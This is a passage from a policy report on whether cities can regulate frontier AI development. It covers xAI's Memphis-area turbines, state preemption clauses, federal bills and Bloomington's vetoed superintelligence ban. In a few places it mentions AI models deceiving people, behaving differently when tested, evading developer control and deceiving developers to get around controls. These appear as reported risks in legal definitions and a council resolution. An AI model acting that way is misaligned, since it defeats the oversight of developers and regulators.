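The company's reasons are unclear, but it was probably not escaping a strict regulator, since Shelby County had also let it run temporary turbines. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI that the Southaven turbines were also exempt, because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months. By April 2026 there were at least 27, able to generate at least 495 MW, according to the NAACP's legal complaint. The NAACP's lawyers later counted 59 without permits, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company,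 xAI*.

Mississippi issued a permit for 41 turbines on March 10, 2026. The NAACP (2026) complained that the state held the hearing nearly three hours away from the affected communities. Opponents appealed in April, arguing that the permit threatened the health of families in South Memphis as well as Mississippi.

### The federal lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch did so on April 14, 2026, in federal court in Mississippi. They want the court to stop the Southaven plant from operating until it has the required permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

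In June the federal government tried to end the case. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the suit threatened national security because it could cut off power to AI that supports military operations. The Act lets the government join any such suit, and the department argued that this right included the power to dismiss the suit, because the Constitution gives the executive branch the job of enforcing federal law and the penalties would go to the US Treasury.

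Judge Debra Brown rejected the argument on October 19. She let the government join the case but held that the Act does not let it end a private suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

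On October 30 Brown also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the plant was not a "mobile source" and that the court did not have to accept the state agency's view, even though the agency had shared that view with xAI. xAI had also argued that private suits under the Act are unconstitutional. Brown answered that the plaintiffs sue on their own behalf and do not exercise the government's power (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

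Her ruling concerned Mississippi's rules and does not bind Shelby County. But it rejects an argument similar to one the county had accepted, that large turbines do not need the usual permits if they are movable and temporary.

These were the latest developments in each permit and case by early December 2026:

| Permit or case | Latest development |
|---|---|
| Shelby County permit for 15 turbines | Expires January 2, 2027 |
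| Appeal against that permit | Local air board dismissed it in December 2025 |
| Mississippi permit for 41 turbines | Opponents appealed in April 2026 |
| NAACP suit over the Southaven plant | Judge let it proceed in October 2026 but has not decided whether xAI broke the law |
| Justice Department's claim against the NAACP | Department filed it in October 2026 |
| Suit over noise from the Southaven plant | Residents filed it in June 2026 as a proposed class action |

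If the NAACP wins, a court could order xAI to shut down the 27 turbines in the complaint, which can generate about 40% of the power that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2's computers can now use. A shutdown could slow work at the site until xAI found other power or got its permits. No local government is a plaintiff in the suit. As in Boston, residents and their allies got judges to examine the risk more closely than local officials did.

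### The council votes on a pause

In August 2026 a council committee approved a moratorium that would have blocked building permits and site plans for new data centers, according to Hardiman's *Council committee passes data center pause*. The moratorium exempted xAI's existing data centers. Wittenberg's *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'* (2026) reported that the sponsor had learned from social media that the company planned a fourth data center. One supporter noted that the city had no rules on how close data centers could be to schools or how much noise they could make. Another member, Janika White, asked whether a moratorium would expose the city to lawsuits.

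An October meeting on the proposed data center moratorium led to protests, calls to the police and a fistfight at City Hall. Two weeks later, on October 20, the moratorium failed 6-6. The council then voted 7-5 to halt data center approvals for 135 days while it reviews zoning and other issues, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. If the halt started that night, it will end in early March 2027. Most reports, including Gainor and Reiss (2026), *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*, give the failed moratorium's length as 18 months, but CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* gives it as a year.

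White's concern was reasonable but perhaps overstated. A federal judge dismissed a developer's lawsuit against Nashville over a similar pause, though the company planned to file an amended complaint. The shorter halt applies only to approvals, so it does not affect data centers already running. Even the longer version would not have affected xAI's current sites.

### Nobody asked about the models

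Local bodies, including the county and the utility, had authority over land use, air, water and electricity, although Logan said at the October meeting, "The only thing that we can do is land use." None of their decisions covered which models xAI trained on Colossus, how it tested them or when it released them. The permit's reports are about emissions, so the county would not learn from them when a training run began.

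No council member, residents' group or plaintiff appears to have proposed such rules, although Michigan Public had reported by September 2024 that Grok had fewer rules than other chatbots and was known for controversial fake images of public figures. Some residents disliked Musk's politics, but opponents' demands were about pollution, water, electricity, noise and secrecy, which local officials had clearer authority to address.

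The Justice Department cited the AI's military value as a reason to stop a pollution case.

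## Can state and national governments overrule a city on AI?

California and Illinois have barred local governments from regulating the most serious risks of frontier AI, so a city in either state that tried to regulate how a company trains its models would conflict with state law. No public body in Memphis tried to do this with xAI. New York has not passed such a ban, and Congress has debated similar ones since 2025 without passing any. Cities have more power over data centers, but states can limit it. Abroad, British ministers have approved data centers that councils refused, and Dutch national politicians resisted one that a town council wanted.

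### The clause in California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. A sentence near the end displaces local rules on the same subject. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a local rule has no force if it meets four conditions:

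- **Who adopted it.** The clause covers any city, county, municipality or local agency, and any "city and county." San Francisco is the only place in California with that last status.
- **When.** The locality adopted the rule on or after January 1, 2025. Lawmakers introduced the bill on January 7 of that year, so the clause also covers anything a city passed while they were debating it.
- **Whom it regulates.** The rule must be "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers." The act defines these as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning.
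- **What it regulates.** The rule must concern how those developers manage catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

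Lawmakers added the clause by amendment. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed it alongside other changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Most of these changes favored developers, so the clause was probably a concession to them too.

### What this leaves San Francisco

California law bars San Francisco from requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, or from ordering them to pause training because a model might escape control. A ballot measure would not get around this, because local voters in California generally have no more lawmaking power than their city council. San Francisco is a charter city, and the state constitution lets such cities run their own municipal affairs even when state law conflicts, but a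 court would be unlikely to treat a risk of mass death as a purely municipal affair.

The clause leaves cities considerable authority. The fire code still applies to an AI laboratory because it applies to every building. The city can also regulate harms that fall below the act's thresholds or are unrelated to catastrophe, unless another law prevents it. The zoning limits that a San Francisco supervisor proposed in December 2026 seem to fall outside the clause, since the stated worries were lost jobs and displaced businesses. If the supervisors justified the same limits by citing the danger of runaway AI, a developer could argue that the limits were really meant to regulate catastrophic risk.

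The definition of a frontier developer also excludes any company that has never begun training a model above 10^26 operations, so the clause does not protect such a company. As an odd result, San Francisco could in principle impose safety rules on a small AI company that it could not impose on OpenAI.

The city also learns little from the state's system. Developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public records law does not cover them. State officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but cities are not on the list. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without company names. The main exception is that a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the San Francisco police or fire department,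 within 24 hours. Only the state attorney general can sue for the act's penalties.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Section 35 of the act, *Public Act 104-0538*, makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State" and denies local governments home rule powers over it. This clause is broader than California's because it covers all regulation of frontier models, whether or not the concern is catastrophic risk. It also has no starting date, so it would displace older ordinances too.

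Section 35 mentions only frontier models, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as prohibiting local governments from regulating AI. An earlier draft would also have stopped home rule cities from regulating how businesses tell consumers that they are using AI, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted that sentence. Section 35 therefore would not stop Chicago from requiring shops to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot.

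New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and does not mention local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York City therefore has more room to regulate frontier developers than San Francisco or Chicago, because the California and Illinois acts displace local rules. It would still face a legal risk, because courts can infer preemption from a detailed state scheme, and the RAISE Act requires disclosure statements, incident reports and fees. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the act, makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, but this helps the city only a little, because the California and Illinois acts contain the same language.

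In 2025, Texas overrode city and county rules on how people and businesses use AI, whereas California's clause concerns the companies that build the most powerful models.

### Congress tries a ten-year ban

Federal law could override both the state acts and local rules. The first serious attempt was part of a 2025 budget bill, which the House passed on May 22. The bill would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years (Dowdall and Conover, *Congress considers moratorium on state and local AI lawmaking*, National Association of Counties). It made exceptions for generally applicable laws, laws that make AI easier to deploy, and reasonable fees based on cost.

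An ordinary zoning code would probably have remained in force as a generally applicable law. A moratorium only on data centers would have been a harder case because it singles out one industry, though it regulates buildings rather than AI systems. The counties' association worried more about AI that counties buy for their own services, and about losing the power to protect residents' data.

The Senate's first version kept the ban and tied compliance to federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99-1 to remove it.

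### The December 2025 executive order

Congress again failed to pass a ban on state AI laws in late 2025. A draft executive order to preempt those laws leaked on November 20, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), and President Trump signed the final version on December 11.

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) puts indirect pressure on state AI laws, since a president cannot preempt state statutes by order. It required the attorney general to create a task force to sue over state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It also required the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and states on the list could lose some of their broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

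The order refers to state laws and never mentions cities or counties, but this omission gives a city little protection. Courts generally apply the same preemption tests to local ordinances as to state laws, and the Justice Department can sue a city without a special task force, as it did over Oakland's nuclear-free zone.

The order treats data centers differently from models. It directed the president's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, but not lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure." That exemption does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms," so the administration could still propose, for example, permit deadlines for every kind of large building. The instruction also binds only the advisers, and Congress can pass a broader law.

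### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen said it would stop both state and local governments from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

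On July 23 the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports from the developers of the most advanced models. It would also let a federal official restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. In return, no "State or political subdivision", which includes cities and counties, could impose new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

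Senate negotiators were working on their own bill by then. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to guard against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. No one had published the text, so its effect on cities was unknown. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills by early December 2026. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders would instead limit data centers nationally.

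The 2025 and 2026 proposals raise different objections. The House's ten-year ban would have removed state and local rules without replacing them with federal ones. Public Citizen raises a similar objection to the June draft, arguing that it would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. The FRONTIER Act would replace local authority with federal duties, much as Congress did for nuclear safety. Its sponsors argue that a single national standard is better than differing state and local rules. This argument is stronger against city rules than against state ones, because a single city's rule could affect a model that people use everywhere. But the argument depends on the federal government using its new powers, because a city could not step in if it didn't.

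### Why Texas counties back down

States control local power over buildings just as they control local power over AI companies. In Texas, cities have more of this power than counties do. Cities of more than 5,000 people can adopt home rule charters, and state law gives cities the power to zone. Counties have only the powers that the state constitution or the legislature grants them, and the legislature has never given them a general power to zone.

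In February 2026, Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, considered a data center moratorium, but the commissioners voted it down after a state senator warned that counties had no authority to adopt one. Hill County adopted a moratorium that year but dropped it once a developer sued. A small county has good reason to give way quickly, because it would risk its budget defending a power it probably does not have.

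Texas counties still have some influence over developers who want something from them. A county can refuse a tax break, but a developer that doesn't need one may build anyway. The state has much stronger powers, such as the permit halt Governor Abbott ordered in September.

Other states limit local control too, as the court rulings in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Maryland showed. A legislature could go further and let the state's utility regulator approve data centers over local objections, as a 2023 Michigan law does for some large wind and solar projects.

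New York has moved the other way with a statewide data center moratorium. A statewide pause spares towns that oppose data centers from writing and defending their own moratoriums, but it also overrules any town that would welcome a project the pause covers.

### Britain approves what councils refused

In England, a developer can appeal to the national government if a council refuses its application, and a minister can take over the decision. Soon after the Labour government took office in July 2024, it took over appeals for two data centers, one in Abbots Langley, Hertfordshire, and the other in Iver, Buckinghamshire. Both sites were in the green belt, land around cities where planning policy restricts building. Ministers approved both projects in 2025.

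Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the Iver approval in the High Court. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a legal error over the project's environmental effects and that the approval should not stand. The error was in how ministers made the decision, and their power to overrule the council was not in doubt. A court can make a minister decide again, but the minister may approve the same project after correcting the error. Similarly, judges in Boston ordered a better study of the BSL-4 laboratory, which eventually opened.

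Since January 2026, developers of large data centers in England have also been able to ask the government to treat a project as nationally significant. If the government agrees, a minister decides the application instead of the local council.

### The Netherlands resists what a town approved

Sometimes a town approves a data center that national politicians oppose. The council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 23,000 people, voted 11-8 in December 2021 to approve a 166-hectare Meta campus, which would have been the country's largest data center. National politicians objected to the amount of electricity and farmland it would use for a foreign company. In February 2022 the government announced a nine-month halt on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, in most of the country.

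The halt alone did not end the Zeewolde project, because the town had already approved its plan. But the national government owned part of the land, and the upper house of parliament pressed the government to delay the project until a national policy was ready. A local party that opposed the campus came first in the March municipal elections. Meta paused the project later that month and abandoned it in July.

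National resistance and the local election came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The national government could withhold land that Meta needed, so it never had to strike down the council's decision.

### Who can overrule whom

The entries below show roughly where things stood in early December 2026. Those on Congress describe what it could do, since it had not yet used these powers.

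| Local decision | Can a state overrule it? | Can a national government overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | Yes. California and Illinois have, and New York has not | Congress could, and the FRONTIER Act would |
| Rules on how businesses use AI | Yes. Texas has | Congress could, and the 2025 House bill would have |
| Bans or pauses on data centers | Yes. Texas gives counties no general zoning power, and courts in Virginia and Pennsylvania reject moratoriums | Congress probably could, but the 2025 executive order leaves most such rules out of its proposed preemption |
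| Refusal of a particular data center | Yes, if the legislature gives a state body the final decision | In England, a minister can on appeal. Congress has not set up anything similar |
| Approval of a particular data center | Yes, by pausing projects or withholding state permits, as New York and Texas have done | The Dutch government could withhold land. US agencies can refuse a federal permit if the project needs one |

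## Has any city tried to regulate AI development itself?

Bloomington, Indiana, has come closest. In November 2026 its city council voted to ban artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far outperform people and improve itself, and the mayor vetoed the ordinance two weeks later. The ban covered distributing and deploying such a system in the city, but not building one. The council has only asked the federal government to act on development. New York City's council has held a hearing on AI safety bills, and San Francisco has debated where laboratories may open. Many other city rules on AI cover only how city staff use it.

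### The resolution that Indiana University opposed

In the summer of 2023, Dave Rollo, a member of the Common Council in Bloomington, Indiana, proposed a resolution on AI. It urged officials at all levels of government to learn about existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It also called for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at every kind of thinking. The moratorium would last until someone could guarantee that the technology was aligned with human values and well-being, according to the Bloomington Common Council's *Memo from Council Office on Resolution 23-13* (2023).

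The resolution would not have bound anyone. Its only immediate effect would have been to have the city clerk mail copies to state legislators, the governor, Indiana's members of Congress and President Biden. Indiana University objected anyway. About six hours before the council met, its attorney told members that the university was worried about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding," according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. The university did not explain how a symbolic vote could affect its grants. One of its vice provosts, a former council member, came to the meeting but did not speak.

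Business leaders objected too. Jen Pearl, president of the Bloomington Economic Development Corporation, said the city should work with the university's researchers instead of "simply calling for a moratorium." John Fernandez, a former mayor, told Rollo in an email that he was not sure the resolution sent a good message. He pointed to research on AI for health care, climate and manufacturing at the university's computing school, the Luddy School.

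Council members did not dispute that worries about AI were legitimate, but few wanted to vote for the resolution. Steve Volan doubted it would influence the state when the state's flagship university opposed it. Jim Sims asked what aligning AI with human values would mean, given how cruelly people have treated one another. Rollo agreed that building a machine with everyone's welfare in mind would be very difficult. After an hour he withdrew the resolution because it lacked a majority.

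### Asking Congress for a halt

On June 10, 2026, the council passed Rollo's new version 9-0. By then, Rollo had contacted the Luddy School about its work on AI safety, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026). The council also had new members, and its president was now Isak Asare, who in 2023 had been a council candidate and co-director of a cybersecurity policy program at the university. AI had also advanced a great deal in three years. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered most.

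The Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks the city's federal representatives to investigate whether people could control a superintelligent AI, halt AGI development "unless AGI safety is guaranteed" with respect to human extinction, and seek international agreements to the same effect. It also calls on other local governments to join the council in raising awareness and developing safeguards.

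No developer can guarantee that a new technology carries no risk of extinction, so Congress would be imposing a permanent ban if it took the resolution's wording literally. Cambridge's review board let gene splicing proceed under conditions without asking scientists to prove that it was harmless. The new wording avoids the question Sims had raised because it requires only that AI not wipe people out, but the summary attached to the resolution still refers to human values and well-being.

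The council relied mostly on other people's warnings as evidence. It cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, open letters signed by researchers, and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there was a 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. It also cited tests in which AI models had deceived people or behaved differently when they detected they were being tested. The most recent evidence was from June 5, five days earlier, when, according to the resolution, Anthropic called for a global pause on developing the most powerful systems.

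Most of the resolution's 18 footnotes cite news stories, interviews and open letters, and one of its claims is inconsistent. The resolution gives a 300,000-fold increase in training computation between 2012 and 2019, with a doubling every 3.43 months, but at that rate the increase would have taken only about five years. The error doesn't affect the main argument. A council that is only asking Congress to act needs less evidence than one writing a binding law, but Bloomington's council passed a binding law five months later.

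### What the ordinance prohibited

Ordinance 2026-29 passed 7-0 on November 4, 2026, with two members absent. Rollo sponsored it and consulted industry experts, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The council intended it to be temporary, because neither the state nor the federal government had passed a law on advanced AI.

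*Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026) described the superintelligence covered by the ban as technology "vastly outperforming any human" in intelligence and improving itself autonomously. Rollo has defined it as an autonomous system that outperforms people in virtually all cognitive fields and improves its own technology without continuous human supervision. Today's chatbots and business software fall outside the ban under either definition.

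*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also ban superintelligence but defines it more broadly. The table compares Bloomington's ordinance, as Rollo and local reporters described it, with Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill.

| | Bloomington's ordinance | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | Vastly outperforms any human | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks |
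| **Self-improvement** | Must improve itself autonomously | Not part of the definition |
| **Near misses** | None reported | Includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that ability |
| **Dangerous capability** | None reported | Also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| **Banned conduct** | Distribution and deployment | Development and deployment |
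| **Less capable AI** | Unaffected | Pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules |

Bloomington's narrower definition protects local businesses but would be hard to apply, because there is no agreed test for whether a system "vastly" outperforms every human. A company could also argue that its system was exempt because an employee was always watching it. By contrast, Seattle's data center limit is a measurable number, and California's definition of a frontier developer depends on a count of computing operations.

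The city could impose civil penalties for a violation or refer the case to the Monroe County prosecutor. The prosecutor would presumably need a state criminal law to bring charges, and Indiana had none on superintelligence.

What the ordinance bans also fits poorly with the council's own fears. In its June resolution, the council warned of an "intelligence explosion," in which an AI keeps improving itself without human guidance. That could happen inside a laboratory before the company released anything, but the ordinance would stop a company only from deploying or distributing such a system in Bloomington, not from training it there. This gap matters little to Bloomington, because frontier developers work elsewhere, but it would matter much more if a city such as San Francisco copied the text.

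### Why the mayor refused to sign

The clerk gave the ordinance to Mayor Kerry Thomson on November 9. Under Indiana law, an ordinance is vetoed if the mayor does not approve it within ten days. On November 19 Thomson announced that she would not sign it, according to WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026). She appears to have signed the June resolution, so her objection was mainly to making the council's position enforceable. "Passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle," she said.

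Thomson gave three main reasons:

- **The local economy.** Bloomington wants high-skill jobs, and she worried that unnecessary barriers would discourage entrepreneurs and researchers from investing there.
- **Authority and enforcement.** The ordinance left open how the city would identify a violation, what power it had to regulate one, and what enforcement would involve.
- **Privacy.** The city might have to monitor private digital activity, which she called "especially troubling" after its recent work to limit government surveillance.

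She was probably referring to an ordinance adopted on October 14. According to the City of Bloomington, it bans automated license plate readers and third-party surveillance cameras.

The economic objection is the weakest of the three. Rollo said the technology covered by the ban was "emphatically not what tech businesses are using here or at IU," and he praised the university's focus on human oversight. Before the vote, the council also amended the ordinance to narrow its scope and address concerns about ordinary users (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). Investors might still avoid a city with an unusual AI law without reading the definition, as Fernandez implied in 2023, but neither he nor Thomson offered evidence that they would.

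Enforcement is a more serious problem. Suppose a company ran a superintelligent system on computers in Texas and a Bloomington resident opened it on a laptop. If that counts as deployment in Bloomington, the city could probably learn about the product from the news, but it would need evidence about local users to prove a violation, which is where Thomson's privacy concern applies. The city might get the evidence from the company's records instead of watching residents, but it would have to force a distant company to hand them over. If that use doesn't count, the ban covers only systems that someone runs or distributes from inside the city, which would probably leave little to regulate.

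Thomson's question about legal authority is also fair. No state or federal law on superintelligence barred the council from acting, which reduces the risk of preemption. But the feared harm is not local, which could make the ban harder to defend in court than Cambridge's rule on nerve agents.

An override needs six votes on the nine-member council, which could first vote on one at its regular meeting on December 2. Seven members had voted for the ordinance, so an override could pass even if one of them changed sides. Without an override, the ordinance has no legal force. After the veto, Rollo told Askins he was still optimistic about writing a version the mayor would sign, and Thomson said she looked forward to working on "clear, enforceable safeguards."

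### Was the point to prompt others?

People mocked the ban, according to Sandweiss, but its supporters hoped it would prompt other cities and higher levels of government to set similar standards. They never expected a city of Bloomington's size to control superintelligence by itself. Rollo argued that the matter was urgent because leading companies were trying to build superintelligence and might succeed soon. He called it "a deadly risk for everyone."

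The strategy has had some success, since Thomson credited the legislation with advancing a national conversation. It is harder to tell whether the legislation has led any official elsewhere to act, because Sanders and Casar were pursuing a federal ban for their own reasons and public concern about AI was already high in 2026.

A workable text matters more if a city wants others to follow its example than if its ban is purely symbolic. Massachusetts towns copied Cambridge's gene-splicing ordinance, in some cases word for word, because it specified whom to regulate, what to require and who would inspect. A council that copied Bloomington's ordinance would inherit the problems Thomson raised. The June resolution is easier to copy because a council only has to agree with it, but it requires much less of anyone.

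### Bills in New York and permits in San Francisco

On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI bills, including ones on third-party validation, whistleblower rewards and safety information. Rules on these subjects would be easier to enforce than a ban on a hypothetical machine, because a city official can check whether a company has hired an outside evaluator or published a document without deciding how intelligent its model is. Cities also usually don't know what happens inside a laboratory, a problem Bloomington did not solve. Whistleblower rewards could help by encouraging employees to report what they know.

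New York's council also has more legal freedom to pass such rules than San Francisco's or Chicago's, although those rules would overlap with the state's RAISE Act.

San Francisco has treated laboratories as a land-use matter. A 2025 proposal would have required an extra permit for laboratories in some industrial zones, and a narrower version followed. The December 2026 push for limits on AI laboratories in protected industrial districts raises the same issue. Such a permit could restrict which buildings AI researchers work in, but not what they build there. A company denied one could rent an ordinary downtown office, as most AI companies in the city already do.

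### Rules on a city's own use of AI

Cities have done much more to govern their own use of AI than to regulate its development. Their rules typically cover systems that a city buys or builds, and some require an employee to check the output before it affects a decision about a resident. The Berkeley Rule of 2026 is one example.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reviewed 24 local AI governance documents from major US cities. It singled out New York City's Local Law 144 as an exception because that law targets private employers and employment agencies. The law requires an independent bias audit before a company uses certain automated hiring tools. The review was preliminary and probably missed many smaller cities, so other cities may also regulate private companies.

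Similar rules exist abroad. The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025) describes five local approaches, including those of Reykjavík and Manchester, that include purchasing rules and staff guidelines graded by risk. At Bloomington's 2023 meeting, resident Peter Dorfman proposed a comparable rule under which the city would never use AI trained on discriminatory data for hiring or financial decisions.

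A rule like Dorfman's avoids most of the difficulties Thomson described. A city needs no special authority to decide which software it buys, and it can enforce the rule by supervising its own staff. But the rule puts little pressure on a frontier developer, because one city is a small customer. If a city refused to buy a company's model, the company could still train the next one, whereas Rollo wanted Congress to stop that training.

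## Could a city license or review a frontier AI laboratory?

A city could probably require a frontier developer to register, report incidents and answer questions in public, unless its state had barred such rules. But the city would struggle to judge whether a model was dangerous, and a company that disliked the rules could move its staff. No city appears to have tried such rules. In *Local Leadership in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and the Tech Oligarchy*, Ronen advises local officials on buying AI, restricting data centers, using taxes and regulating harmful products, but does not list licensing laboratories as an option.

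### A hypothetical ordinance

Suppose a city in a state with no law on frontier developers copies the structure of Cambridge's gene-splicing ordinance. (California would void most of the result, and Illinois probably all of it.) The ordinance has five clauses:

1. **Registration.** Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has at least ten staff in the city, needs a permit each year.
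2. **Framework.** The company must follow the safety framework it has published.
3. **Review board.** Nine residents, with three technical advisers, examine each application and publish their findings. The city manager makes the decision.
4. **Incident reports.** The company must report serious incidents within 24 hours.
5. **Inspection.** Inspectors may enter the company's offices and read its safety records.

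The penalties, also taken from Cambridge, are $300 a day for each violation and closure if there is an immediate threat. One violation that lasted all year would cost about $110,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Closure would also be less effective than it is in biology. Closing a gene-splicing laboratory stops the work because the cultures and equipment are inside, but if a city closed an AI office, the models would keep running in other states and the staff could work from home.

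### Registration

The register would show the city which developers were present, who owned them and whom to call in an emergency. This information is modest but useful, as Reedley and the Cambridge firefighters found when they did not know what was inside a building. A clerk could check most of the form, but the city would have to rely on the company's own figure for the computing threshold. California's legislature saw this problem and told a state agency to consider, when it reviews the definition, whether outsiders can verify it.

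A company could avoid registering by keeping nine people in the city or moving its researchers into a separate subsidiary. In Boston, each institution with its own federal tax number needs its own biological laboratory permit, according to the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations Frequently Asked Questions* (2019). That protects a hospital from losing its permit over another hospital's mistake, but if a city copied the rule for AI, a developer could divide itself up to avoid registering. A city could prevent this by counting affiliates together, as California does when it calculates a developer's revenue.

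The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large developer, from 2027, to have a current disclosure statement on file with the state before it does any work there on building, releasing or running a frontier model. The developer must renew the statement every two years. A New York City register would add little to the state's beyond local addresses and staff numbers.

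### The developer's own safety framework

This clause would make a developer's own plan binding, just as Cambridge made federal guidelines binding on private companies that could otherwise ignore them. California already does this for large developers. The act's text in the AGORA database requires them to explain how they decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, reduce the risk, use outside assessors and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They must also cover risks from using models inside the company.

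Residents could judge whether a company has kept some promises but not others. If its framework requires an outside security test before each release, a resident can compare the date of the test with the date of the release. If the company promises "adequate" safeguards, only a specialist can judge whether it has them, and specialists may disagree.

If a city enforced a company's framework, the company could most easily avoid its commitments by rewriting the framework. California lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A city could borrow from Cambridge's 1993 ordinance, which gave the commissioner 60 days to object when NIH changed its guidelines. The old commitments would then bind the company until the city accepted the new ones. But companies would write vaguer frameworks, which could leave the city with weaker commitments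 than it gets when they are voluntary.

### The review board

The 1976 Cambridge board succeeded partly because the city manager gave it a narrow question, and an AI board would need one too. After hearing witnesses, nine residents could judge whether the company does what it has promised and whether the city would hear about it if something went wrong. They would find it too hard to judge whether a model is safe.

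A city would have difficulty finding impartial advisers. People who understand frontier models have often worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or have campaigned against one. The city manager in 1976 had a similar problem with biologists, and he solved it by having experts testify and residents decide.

Speed would be harder to fix. According to Farland, when Boston reviewed its BSL-4 laboratory, two committee members took charge of each section, the city sent their comments to the university, and the committee then reviewed the edited documents. The process took more than a year. Developers release new models several times a year, so a board working at that pace would usually be studying a model the company had already replaced. Boston gives itself only 30 days to review a new BSL-3 research plan. An AI board could meet that deadline, but it would only have time to check documents.

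A company could frustrate the board by sending it thousands of pages or a lawyer who knows little about the work. Cambridge's rules limit this by requiring applicants to appear before the committee and describe their research, facilities and schedule (Cambridge Biosafety Committee, *Policies and Procedures*, 2017).

### Incident reports

Boston learned the value of mandatory reporting when Boston University researchers caught rabbit fever and the university did not tell the city's health agency until six months after the first two infections, as Miller reported. Boston now requires laboratories to report spills, possible exposures and failures of major equipment such as ventilation, even if nobody falls ill, according to the Boston Planning & Development Agency's *Health & Safety of Research Laboratory Development* (2024).

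California's rules for AI are narrower. If someone steals a model's weights, or a model escapes its developer's control, the developer generally has to report it only if this leads to death, injury or catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

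A local clause could cover near misses like that one. It would work best if it listed events that take little judgment to identify, such as an outsider obtaining the weights, a model entering a computer system without permission, or the company switching off a safeguard named in its framework. Residents could understand a report of such an event more easily than a test of a model's abilities. The clause would still miss anything the company failed to notice, and a company that wanted to hide an incident could dispute whether it had happened in the city.

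### Inspection

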